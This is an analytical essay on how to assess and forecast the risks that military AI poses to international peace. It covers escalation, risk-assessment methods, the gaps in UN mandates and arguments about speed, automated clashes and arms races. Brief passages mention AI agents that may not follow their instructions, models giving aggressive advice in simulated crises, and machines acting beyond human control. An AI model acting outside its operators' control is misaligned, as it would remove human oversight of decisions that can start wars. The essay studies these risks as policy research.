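# Assessing and forecasting the risks that military AI poses to international peace and security

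## What is being assessed, and what counts as evidence

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from scheduling truck repairs to picking targets. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses "artificial intelligence" as a catch-all for computational techniques that let machines solve problems that once required human thought, such as interpreting an image or producing language. Armed forces have had some of this technology for decades and are now adopting much more. Governments disagree about whether this makes war between states more likely, less likely or neither. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because the event people fear most, a war between major powers in which AI plays a part, has never happened.

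### What armed forces use AI for

Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) sort the uses into six groups in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN. The table below uses their groups, with examples from *Responsible by Design* (2025) by GC REAIM, an international commission. The Dutch government launched the commission in 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which was followed by summits in 2024 and 2026.

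| Function | What the software does | An example as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Plans missions, analyses targets, compares courses of action | NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the company Palantir |
| Information and intelligence | Sifts sensor data, satellite images and intercepted traffic | Researchers at a Chinese military academy built ChatBIT, a language model for processing intelligence, on Meta's Llama |
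| Advanced autonomy | Steers vehicles and weapons with little or no supervision; defends or attacks networks | Israel's Harpy munition finds and destroys radars by itself |
| Logistics | Predicts failures, routes supplies | The US Army forecasts wear on equipment and services it early |
| Training and simulation | Generates opponents and scenarios | Xi'an Technological University built a battle simulator with DeepSeek |
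| Administration and support | Handles recruitment, medical and financial work | Britain's defence ministry checks applicants' medical records |

Most military uses of AI involve no weapon. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Such weapons fall under advanced autonomy, which also includes unarmed vehicles and software that guards networks. Autonomous weapons are not especially new. By GC REAIM's count, more than forty states have deployed close-in weapon systems since the 1980s. These ship-mounted defences can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own.

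Command and control may matter more for relations between states. The typical tool is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a human, who decides. Although the software does not carry out attacks, it can influence what a commander believes about a rival, especially if the commander is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. For years, UN talks dealt only with autonomous weapons and left these systems out.

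In September 2025, GC REAIM knew of no fielded AI system that leaders regularly used for decisions of national strategy, such as whether to start or end hostilities. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making. They add that secrecy makes any detailed discussion of nuclear command systems partly speculative.

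### One attack, or relations between states

Suppose a drone's image classifier mistakes a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher, and the operator fires. The error affects a single attack. People die who should not have, and lawyers ask who is responsible.

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with defences that react faster than any officer can, and each government knows this about the other. During a crisis, each has a reason to shoot first, since waiting may leave no time to respond. War has become more likely before either side has fired. This is a strategic effect, meaning one that changes relations between states, such as the chance of war, its spread or an arms race. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe the extreme version, a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other in microseconds and a crisis intensifies before commanders can intervene.

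A single attack can have strategic effects. If the classifier mistakes a rival state's patrol boat for a smuggler's, the same software error can start a crisis. The law and ethics of individual strikes are a large, separate subject, and they bear on war between states mainly when one state's mistaken strike gives another a grievance.

### Escalation and stability

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph that the research organisation RAND prepared for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one participant considers significant. These lines are subjective, so one side can cross one without noticing. In 1995, for example, NATO planners in Bosnia sent Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target for purely practical reasons. Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles in that war before, considered this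 a major escalation.

That was inadvertent escalation, because NATO meant to fire but did not realise it was crossing the other side's line. Escalation is deliberate when a side chooses it, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is accidental when nobody intended the act, as when a crew bombs the wrong target or strays over a border. The distinction matters because each type has to be prevented differently. Threats and visible defences may deter deliberate escalation, but they do nothing to prevent accidents, which call for training, discipline and sensible rules of engagement. They also do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, for which each side needs to learn where the other's lines are.

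AI makes these labels a little harder to apply. If an autonomous weapon fires on a ship that no officer chose as a target, the escalation is accidental, even though the software ran as written. If a general approves a strike recommended by a decision-support system without foreseeing that the rival will regard it as an outrage, the escalation is inadvertent. If a leader escalates because a machine's analysis convinced them that doing so would bring an advantage, the escalation is deliberate.

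Strategic stability is a condition in which no state gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build more arms. Among nuclear powers, it depends largely on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. A government with these forces can wait to find out whether an ambiguous warning is real. Without them, it faces what *Dangerous Thresholds* calls "use-or-lose" pressure, because if it waits and the warning was real, it may have no weapons left to fire.

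Secrecy can protect a nuclear arsenal from a first strike, as can large numbers or hardened sites. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, a chapter on past nuclear dangers, discusses the crises between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2002. He thinks it unlikely that either could have disarmed the other, because each kept its storage and launch sites secret. Software that sifts satellite images can therefore directly affect stability by helping a rival find the weapons, even if it controls no weapons itself. The part of the definition about arms covers a slower kind of harm, in which states rush unproven systems into service because they fear a rival will do so first.

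### Risk as a list

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote when the safety of nuclear reactors was in dispute, and their vocabulary has lasted. They first separate risk from uncertainty, since risk also involves some possible loss, and then from hazard. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, and crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* a small one. To state a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set:

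$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i\rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common practice of shortening this to "probability times consequence", because very different risks can have the same product. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that kills ten million people has the same product as the certainty of border clashes that kill ten thousand, but no defence ministry would treat the two alike. Scouras rejects multiplication for the same reason in the introduction to the 2021 volume on nuclear risk that includes Bennett's chapter. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

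Any list of scenarios is finite and may omit the one that ends up causing harm. Kaplan and Garrick therefore add a line, $N+1$, for everything else, and ask what probability it deserves. With a technology as new as military AI, that line may account for much of the total probability. They also observe that every option has unlisted scenarios, including whatever a country does instead of building reactors. Likewise, a government that declines to adopt AI still runs some risk of war, possibly through slower or worse-informed decisions. An assessment therefore has to compare two lists, one with the AI and one without, and nobody knows the probabilities in the second list very well either.

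Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, so even an event that has never occurred can have a probability. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed thousand. On this definition, analysts can give a probability even when data are scarce, but they should say how unsure they are. Scouras adds that a likelihood means little without a time frame. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year comes to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent, over a century.

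The triplets help distinguish risk identification from risk assessment, which people often conflate. Risk identification lists what could go wrong and how. For example, a decision-support system misclassifies a rival's exercise as mobilisation, a general raises the alert level, and the rival responds in kind. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe each listed path is, and how certain one can be. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, contrasts qualitative assessments, which describe risks with adjectives such as "small", with quantitative ones, which give probabilities and consequences. Risk matrices are usually used for qualitative assessments and fault trees for quantitative ones. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, uses "escalation risk" to mean the probability and consequence of an enemy responding to one's own actions with more intense or wider force, which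 is only one part of the risk to be assessed.

A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a given date. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) similarly defines forecasting as estimating the probability of specified events. For example, a forecaster might give a 2 per cent chance that American and Chinese forces exchange fire before the end of 2028. When the date passes, anyone can check whether the event happened, and can score the forecaster over many such forecasts. But even an accurate forecast of this kind would not show how AI affects the risk. That would require two forecasts, one assuming that both sides use AI and one assuming that they do not, and only the forecast whose assumption turned out to be true could be checked.

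### Evidence about a war that has not happened

A path to war is a chain, and its probability is the product of its links, each one conditional on those before it. For the misread exercise:

$$p(\text{war by this path}) = p(\text{crisis}) \times p(\text{bad advice} \mid \text{crisis}) \times p(\text{leader acts on it} \mid \dots) \times p(\text{rival escalates to war} \mid \dots)$$

Most evidence bears on one link at a time, so the useful thing to ask of a study is which link it touches.

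The causal links come first from theory. For example, if leaders fear losing their weapons, it follows that anything that shortens warning time makes them more likely to fire early. Such an argument can show that a path is possible and what conditions it needs, but not how often those conditions hold. Rival theories also fit the record equally well, because it contains no nuclear war between major powers. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* states that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war".

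Historical analogy draws on the decisions of leaders who were actually afraid. RAND's *Managing Escalation*, for instance, examines how well decision-makers in three crises between nuclear-armed powers could identify the other side's red lines. Bennett argues that such cases let researchers trace how disaster nearly came about, and that a fuller list of close calls would set a lower bound on the risk. He does not expect precise probabilities from them. The cases are few, and researchers have to decide which ones count, a difficulty that *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) also raises. Governments also hide their near misses. The public learned only in 2002 that a Soviet submarine captain had reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a fellow officer had talked him out of it. None of these crises involved anything like present-day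 AI, so researchers who draw an analogy must also argue that AI would not have changed the outcome, or would have changed it in a particular way.

Asking experts is attractive because they can estimate the probability of the whole chain at once. But their estimates measure their confidence, which varies a great deal even among people who saw the same events. Scouras compares two estimates of the Cuban crisis. President Kennedy thought the chance of war had been somewhere between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. The difference between "war" and "nuclear war" may explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it. Military AI is harder still to judge because hardly anyone knows the software, the weapons and the rival's politics equally well.

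Researchers can also run wargames, which are structured simulations of a conflict in which human or AI players make the decisions. Wargames often produce outcomes their designers did not expect, so they help researchers identify new scenarios. They are a poor basis for estimating how often those scenarios would occur, because organisers seldom run the same game enough times and human players know that nobody will die.

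A survey experiment is less rich than a wargame but gives researchers more control. They might tell a randomly chosen half of their respondents that a warning came from an AI system, and tell the rest that it came from human analysts. Any difference in the answers beyond chance is then the effect of that one detail, which no historian could isolate. But the experiment measures only what individuals say they would do after reading a few paragraphs. In a real crisis, cabinet members argue with each other, consult allies, and could lose their careers and cities.

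Tests of AI models provide evidence about the "bad advice" link. Researchers have a language model play an adviser or head of state in an invented crisis, and they can repeat the run hundreds of times with a single sentence changed. The results are good evidence of how that model behaves under those instructions, but it is much less clear how far they apply to a system in military service. Such a system may have different training, data and safeguards, most of them secret, and newer models replace the tested ones within months. Unless the tests include people, they also leave out the possibility that an officer would read the advice and ignore it.

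Field evidence comes from wars in which forces use AI against enemies who jam and deceive it. It can show which systems work outside the laboratory and how tired, hurried officers respond to their recommendations. But much of the information comes from belligerents and manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate or conceal. The AI's effect is also hard to isolate because nobody can rerun the war without it, and two major powers have not yet fought such a war directly against each other. Even so, field evidence is the best available check on artificial methods such as wargames and survey experiments, whose results may agree only because no participant was in danger.

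## Why these effects are called underexplored

Diplomats and disarmament researchers often describe the strategic effects of military AI as neglected. GC REAIM makes the claim most plainly, writing in the introduction to its 2025 report that governance initiatives have concentrated either on civilian AI or on autonomous weapons and have "inadvertently" neglected the wider strategic implications. UNIDIR similarly says that multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons until recently.

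This claim is about what governments discuss and negotiate, and it leaves open how much scholars have written. "Nobody is negotiating about this" is easily confused with "nobody has studied this", but the two need different evidence. GC REAIM cites no source for the claim and presents its own work as filling the gap. UNIDIR described much the same gap in *A new home for AI governance* (2026), an interview it published on the day it opened a centre to close that gap. Because both organisations have a stake in the gap, their accounts of its size need checking against the record. The record supports most of the claim, but not the word "inadvertently".

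### Mandates that separate civilian from military AI

The UN has a standing scientific body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but states limited it to the non-military domain when they created it in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel would otherwise be a natural place to weigh the evidence on AI and war. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel describes it as an "early-warning system and evidence engine". Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and review existing research in an annual report.

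In section 4.2 of its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes the resolution and explains that the report therefore does not address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons. The report also leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies wherever that concerns the military domain. A reader could easily miss the omission, because one of the report's seven domains, as the United Nations (2026) listed them at its release, covers "security". Just before section 4.2, the panel gives seven examples of areas where the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions. These range from labour markets to the AI supply chain and do not include relations between armed states.

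The limit developed over successive drafts of the resolution. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military domain" only described the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the panel derives. The third revision, from June 2025, added that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. The fourth, dated 17 July, extended the limit to the activities of the panel and of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting set up by the same resolution. The Assembly adopted this wording almost unchanged on 26 August.

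Delegates tightened the exclusion in two successive drafts, so it was probably deliberate. The drafts don't show who asked for it or why. One plausible reason is that it helped secure consensus. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, whereas the United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on military AI that December. The Assembly might never have created a panel that was allowed to examine their armed forces.

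When the UN General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, it made a matching exclusion by specifying that its resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, did not cover civilian AI. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation within the UN between civilian and military AI.

Civilian and military AI overlap. The Chinese military tool ChatBIT is built on a civilian model, Llama, and a flaw in such a model may well survive the conversion. The UN panel can and does report that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, but it can't examine what this means for a military headquarters that relies on an agent in a crisis. The diplomats who discuss military AI can raise that question, but they have no scientific panel to answer it. GC REAIM proposed an expert network on military AI that would work closely with the UN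 panel, but it published the proposal in September 2025, a month after the Assembly had barred the panel from the subject.

Rules for companies have a similar gap. Bruun and colleagues describe the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which most major AI companies outside China have signed. It directs developers of the most capable models to assess four risks by default: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer could assess all four thoroughly without examining how its model would advise a general during a standoff. Meanwhile, the European Commission has made defence one of eleven flagship sectors in its strategy for spreading the use of AI. The EU used to keep military and civilian AI apart, and it seems to be dropping that separation faster when it promotes AI than when it assesses the risks.

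The UN exclusion could end fairly soon. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

### Where governments put their attention

In its 2024 resolution on military AI, the Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on uses other than autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General's resulting report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (A/80/78), was published in June 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that 31 states sent views. A year earlier, 73 had done so for a similar report on autonomous weapons. Those are about 16 and 38 per cent of the UN's 193 members.

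The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), mentions submissions that arrived after the deadline, so 31 may be too low. A government that sent nothing may also still care about the issue. The Assembly's next resolution on military AI had 68 sponsors, more than twice the number of states that had sent views. Sponsoring a resolution takes little work, whereas writing a national position on decision-support software requires officials who understand the software. Bruun and colleagues similarly conclude that states have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. Governments have discussed those weapons for more than a decade, so many foreign ministries could presumably start from an earlier position.

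The Secretary-General's report on military AI summarises the views that governments submitted, "without prejudice to their individual positions", and adds his own conclusions. The UN's panel of forty scientists, which weighs research, covers only civilian AI.

The digest does a respectable job of identifying risks. Bruun and colleagues report that states named miscalculation, unintended escalation and less time for targeting decisions among the dangers, and better situational awareness and fewer errors than humans make among the benefits. These effects change the chance of war in opposite directions, and a compilation of views cannot show which is stronger. Governments did not ask anyone to find out, either. None of the eleven priorities they set for further dialogue, which include definitions, data governance and compliance with international law, concerns estimating what AI does to crises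 or to strategic stability. The closest is transparency and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps states take to try to reduce misreading and mistrust.

The much longer talks on autonomous weapons haven't filled the gap. Since 2017 an expert group has led these talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty. They centre on international humanitarian law, which governs how forces may fight, so delegates tend to focus on single attacks. In 2025 they argued over whether the definition of such a weapon should include the word "lethal", and whether the weapon must identify targets as well as select and engage them. Both questions are worth settling before writing a treaty, but the answers wouldn't help anyone judge whether two navies with very fast defences are more likely to fight. In May of that year, 96 states took part in two days of General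 Assembly consultations in New York, where many delegations welcomed the chance to raise wider security problems, such as the spread of these weapons to non-state groups.

Single attacks are also easier to explain to the public. In October 2026 UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, briefed journalists on military AI in general. According to Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026), he spoke about intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and the nuclear domain. But the question he asked the journalists was about autonomous weapons, even though his institute was trying to widen the discussion: "Are we going to let machines target and kill human beings?"

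Attention has shifted since 2023, and UNIDIR credits the REAIM summits and a US-led political declaration on military AI with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons. The Security Council held three formal meetings on AI, peace and security between 2023 and 2025. GC REAIM's description therefore fits the decade before 2023 better than the present. However, Bruun and colleagues found that many of the conversations in 2025 were exploratory and concerned terminology and lists of worries.

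### What researchers cannot observe

University departments have difficulty studying the subject because of problems with evidence. Mandates and diplomatic habits don't explain why they would leave it alone, since nobody confines academics to the non-military domain.

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. GC REAIM points out that classification makes an adversary's technology harder to assess, and the assessment more valuable. Outside researchers face the same barrier and have fewer ways around it. To find out whether a decision-support system makes commanders readier to escalate, for example, they would need to know what the system recommended, how often officers followed it, and what those officers would otherwise have done. Armed forces hold the first two pieces of information, and finding out the third requires an experiment with officers, which also needs the forces' consent. Secrecy hinders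 theory much less, because a scholar does not need a security clearance to work out how short warning times create use-or-lose pressure.

Incident data are missing for related reasons. Public records of civilian AI failures have begun to accumulate, and the panel could cite an incident monitor at the OECD, a tracker at MIT and a draft EU template for reporting serious incidents. An armed force whose software mistakes an exercise for an attack has good reasons to keep quiet, since the news would help its enemies and embarrass its government. This secrecy also hampers studies of current wars. Even a leaked list of failures would be hard to interpret without a count of the times the software ran correctly. For example, ten false alarms would be scandalous if the software had issued a dozen warnings, but might be fewer than human analysts would produce if it had issued a million.

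If every archive opened tomorrow, major wars would still be too rare to count. Suppose, unrealistically, that the annual probability $p$ of such a war is constant and each year is independent of the last. After $n$ years without one, the highest value of $p$ that the record does not reject, at the conventional 5 per cent level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

The world has gone roughly eighty years without a nuclear war between major powers, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the annual probability of one at about 3.7 per cent. If a new kind of AI has been in military use for three years without such a war, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 63 per cent. Those three years therefore rule out almost nothing about the AI's effect on the risk.

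Detecting a change in the risk is harder still. Suppose the annual probability of war had been 1 per cent and AI doubled it to 2 per cent. Even a statistician who knew the old rate exactly would need about 900 years of data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the same 5 per cent significance level. Researchers can't wait that long, so they study earlier links in the causal chain.

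### A technology with no starting date

Military AI has no clear dividing line that would let historians compare the years before and after it, or the states with and without it. GC REAIM notes that armed forces have used AI to varying degrees ever since it emerged. Two countries might also both count as users even if one uses AI only to schedule truck repairs. Historians can at least try to make these comparisons for nuclear weapons, which arrived in 1945 and which few states have.

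The meaning of "AI" has also changed, as the panel describes, from symbolic programs to machine learning, then to generative models and now to agents. Even a sound 2020 study of image classifiers may be of little help in assessing a language model that drafts options for a commander.

Military AI has many uses, and their effects may cancel out. For example, better satellite analysis might calm a crisis by giving leaders more warning, while faster air defences might worsen it by giving them less time. A study that treats both as "AI adoption" could find no overall effect even if each effect is large. Studying one function at a time would avoid this, but it would require many more studies, and someone would still have to work out how the functions interact.

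### Money

Of the explanations people give, a lack of funding has the least evidence behind it. Governments pay for some of the work. RAND wrote *Dangerous Thresholds* for the US Air Force, the Dutch foreign ministry launched GC REAIM, and, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), UNIDIR's new centre has received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Some of these funders also run the armed forces under study, which might steer researchers away from awkward questions.

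Work on civilian AI is not obviously better funded than work on military AI. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the scientific panel on civilian AI from existing resources, and invited donors to contribute voluntarily. The claim that research on strategic effects is underfunded is a guess until someone compares spending on it with spending on other topics, such as the law of autonomous weapons.

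### Plenty of theory, few tests

One objection is that theorists have written a lot about AI and war since about 2018, and only tests are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which Boulanin and colleagues published at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2020, addresses the supposedly neglected subject. Specialists are already familiar with the main scenarios, such as the "flash war" and the exposed second-strike force.

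UNIDIR's Geiss said in the institute's interview that the challenge "is not a lack of effort". He thinks the efforts run in parallel, in communities that don't connect well. His colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli added that people have often discussed strategic stability and the dynamics of conflict in specialised and fragmented settings. Their remarks imply that many people have explored the subject without reading each other's work. This is a weaker complaint than GC REAIM's, and probably a more accurate one.

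The obstacles described above also favour the counterclaim that theory is plentiful and tests are few. Secrecy, the lack of incidents to study, the rarity of wars and a loosely defined technology all make measurement difficult, but they do not prevent reasoning about what might happen. One would therefore expect the literature to contain more argument than data. A systematic review that sorted publications into tests and arguments would be much better evidence than this expectation. Neither GC REAIM nor UNIDIR cites such a review when it describes the gap, and anyone making the counterclaim would need one too.

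Such a review would also need to record which step on the path to war each study tests. If ten experiments tested whether AI gives aggressive advice and none tested whether leaders follow it, the probability of the whole path would remain as uncertain as before.

In terms of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, the field has a long list of scenarios, $s_i$, but hardly any well-supported probabilities, $p_i$. "Underexplored" therefore fits the probabilities but not the scenarios. Another essay on how a flash war could start would add little unless it identified a path not already listed or a condition that someone could check.

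### UNIDIR's centre and forum

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026. The centre covers military AI, including command and control, and wider subjects such as cyber operations and disinformation. This makes it the UN's closest military counterpart to the scientific panel, though it is much smaller. UNIDIR staff run it, with an advisory council and a consultative forum. UNIDIR argues that no other forum covers AI's security implications comprehensively and continuously.

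The centre seems better suited to addressing fragmentation than the shortage of tests. Its research plans consist largely of synthesis, foresight and "horizon scanning" (a systematic watch for new developments). Its early priorities include AI agents, the spread of AI capabilities, guidance for national defence strategies and a shared lexicon. Researchers need the lexicon because they can't compare countries' use of AI until they agree on what to count. The centre also intends to map gaps in the field, and if it does this by sorting and counting studies, it could produce the missing review.

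UNIDIR planned to launch the forum, which is part of the centre, on 22 October 2026 to bring governments, companies, academics and civil society together on military AI. ABC News described Geiss as vague about what it would do. Companies build many of the systems and test them before delivery, so researchers could get around part of the secrecy if some companies shared their results. However, participation is open and the guidelines UNIDIR is developing for industry are voluntary, so a company could withhold embarrassing results.

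Two days before the planned launch, Geiss told reporters that it was difficult to assess how close the world is to machines acting outside human control. He called that uncertainty "the issue we're trying to resolve here". He said AI is entering so many areas, including early warning and reconnaissance, that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

Loss of control is distinct from war, since software could escape its operators and do little harm, and two governments in full control of their machines could still choose to fight. But Geiss's difficulty is partly one of measurement. An officer who approves 95 of every 100 recommendations may be carefully judging the output of a good system or may have stopped reading it, and the approval rate would be the same. To tell these cases apart, an assessor would have to insert some recommendations known to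 be wrong and see whether the officer rejected them, which only an armed force can permit.

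## The case that military AI makes war likelier and harder to contain

Machine-learning researchers Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) set out one of the fullest versions of this case in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, presented at a conference in their field. They argued that autonomous weapons make war politically easier and therefore more frequent. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a report from the Global Challenges Foundation, worries more about decision-support systems. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, is the most guarded of the three. In *Converging Risks* (2026), it says it thinks AI is shrinking the margin for error in a crisis but doesn't think instability is inevitable.

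Two humanitarian organisations reach similar conclusions, mainly out of concern for the people autonomous weapons might kill. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups formed in 2013, wants a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty to regulate them, and in November 2026 it regretted that a review conference in Geneva had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate one. Four days later its president told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Human control also matters in war between states, because an officer who can call off an attack can also stop an exchange of fire from growing.

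### Less time to decide

If a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive and AI cuts the time needed to confirm the warning from ten minutes to one, the leader has nine more minutes to think, because AI does not shorten the missile's flight. Anyone who expects AI to leave leaders with less time has to explain what would use up the minutes saved.

The Federation of American Scientists thinks that pressure from within organisations and from rivals uses up the time AI saves in analysis. When analysis arrives within seconds, officials come to expect a decision soon afterwards. Commanders pass decisions down to smaller groups, who consult fewer colleagues and check fewer sources. If the rival's forces have also sped up, a pause to verify may look like weakness or give the rival the first move. Each side then has to be fast because the other is. Garcia fears that leaders will end up authorising responses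 pre-emptively, before they fully understand the situation.

The lost minutes matter because checking a warning takes time. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American attack was false. Proponents of this view doubt that a hurried officer would overrule a more persuasive machine, and experiments have begun to test how readily people defer to AI advice. Petrov's warning also came from an automated system, so people do not always defer to machines, but his case is a poor reason for confidence because so much depended on one man.

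Time pressure is more dangerous in some countries than in others. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) points to Russia and the United States, which keep nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes of a warning. France has no such policy, and China and India typically store warheads away from their launchers in peacetime, which adds a delay that faster software can't remove. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles between them would take less time to arrive.

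Officials may also have more to think about in the time they have. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto told a forum in New York that governments will have to track how complex machines behave as well as what other states intend.

### Automated systems that react to each other

A weapon that protects soldiers could also start a clash. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an armed robot that patrols a tense border in place of soldiers. Guards on the other side fire warning shots, and the robot's software classifies the shots as an attack and returns fire. If the other side has robots too, they may also fire back without anyone deciding to.

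Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each system responds. Suppose each reply is $k$ times as forceful as the act that provoked it, so the $n$th reply is $k^n$ times as forceful as the first act. Twenty replies then multiply the force by about 38 if $k = 1.2$, but reduce it to about 1 per cent of its initial level if $k = 0.8$. Speed alone therefore doesn't cause escalation, and two fast systems that respond with less force than they receive could end a skirmish before any officer knew of it.

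Nobody knows $k$ for a pair of rival systems. Each government keeps its software secret, so the two systems may first interact in a real crisis. Machine-learning systems are also brittle. Their performance can fall quickly in conditions outside the training data, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper. Training data contain few examples of a clash between major powers, and none that involve the rival's newest software. Twenty replies between machines might take seconds, whereas twenty between soldiers might take days, which would give leaders time to telephone each other.

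People can add to the confusion by misreading what the machines have done. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a government may mistake a rival's software failure for a deliberate signal and respond, and that the rival may then see the response as unprovoked. Zatsepina (2026), who studies Russia, adds that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently, which could make such misreadings more likely.

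Escalation is more dangerous when the same equipment has both conventional and nuclear uses. SIPRI's examples include American early-warning satellites, which detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers, whose missiles can carry either kind of warhead. A decision-support system might recommend striking a radar for purely conventional reasons, but the rival could see the strike as an attempt to blind its nuclear forces. This would be inadvertent escalation, like NATO's use of cruise missiles in Bosnia, but against an opponent with nuclear weapons. The commander could not undo the strike, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that leaders often find it politically damaging to reverse course.

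Tests of language models in simulated crises offer some evidence about one part of this path, the advice that software gives.

### Force that costs fewer soldiers

The mechanisms so far involve errors or haste, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) describe one that would operate even if autonomous weapons worked perfectly. When fewer of a country's soldiers die, its leaders face less opposition at home, so they may fight when they would otherwise have negotiated. This makes it easier to invade a much weaker opponent. It also makes small clashes between equals more frequent, and each could grow into a larger war.

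They assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons will not increase civilian casualties. They consider this optimistic, but it lets them show that safer individual wars could still produce a more violent world. If autonomous weapons halved the average deaths per war but the number of wars more than doubled, total deaths would still rise. Better engineering doesn't solve this problem and may worsen it, since more capable weapons can replace more soldiers.

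If the weaker side can't inflict casualties on the battlefield, it may try to deter attack through terrorism, assassination or violence against civilians. Having fewer soldiers present also means fewer witnesses, so a government can more easily hide a failed operation or a war crime from the public.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues' main remedy is to forbid the use of autonomous weapons without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield. The proposal is uncomfortable because it requires a government to endanger its own soldiers, partly to restrain itself. It also depends on leaders caring about military deaths. Autonomous weapons may give an elected leader much more political freedom to go to war but add little for a ruler who already tolerates heavy losses. It seems plausible that these weapons make war more likely, at least for democracies, but the size of the effect is unknown, and the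 paper does not estimate how many additional wars to expect.

### Racing to field untested systems

Governments' uncertainty about how much military AI will matter can drive an arms race. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers may overestimate the technology because they fear investing too little. A rival sees the investment and responds with its own. Forces also need combat to find out whether the systems work, which could tempt governments to seek a conflict to test them.

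Some of the pressure to field AI quickly comes from inside armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists reports that organisations often measure success by how many AI systems they have fielded, or how quickly. An officer judged on those measures has little reason to ask for more testing. Commercial developers are used to releasing software and patching it later, which is a poor way to develop a system that warns of attack.

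A simple game shows when two states could escape this race. Each chooses either to wait until a system has passed its tests or to field it immediately. Each cell of the table gives state A's payoff first and state B's second.

| | B waits | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fields** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two rival states do best if both wait to field military AI, because each ends up with a tested system and a calmer rival. If both field it early, each risks accidents and neither gains a lead. If only one does, it gains a lead, but it also has an untested weapon and a frightened rival.

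Let $q$ be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will wait. Waiting gives A an expected payoff of $3q$. Fielding gives $2q + 1(1-q) = 1 + q$. Waiting is therefore better when

$$3q > 1 + q, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

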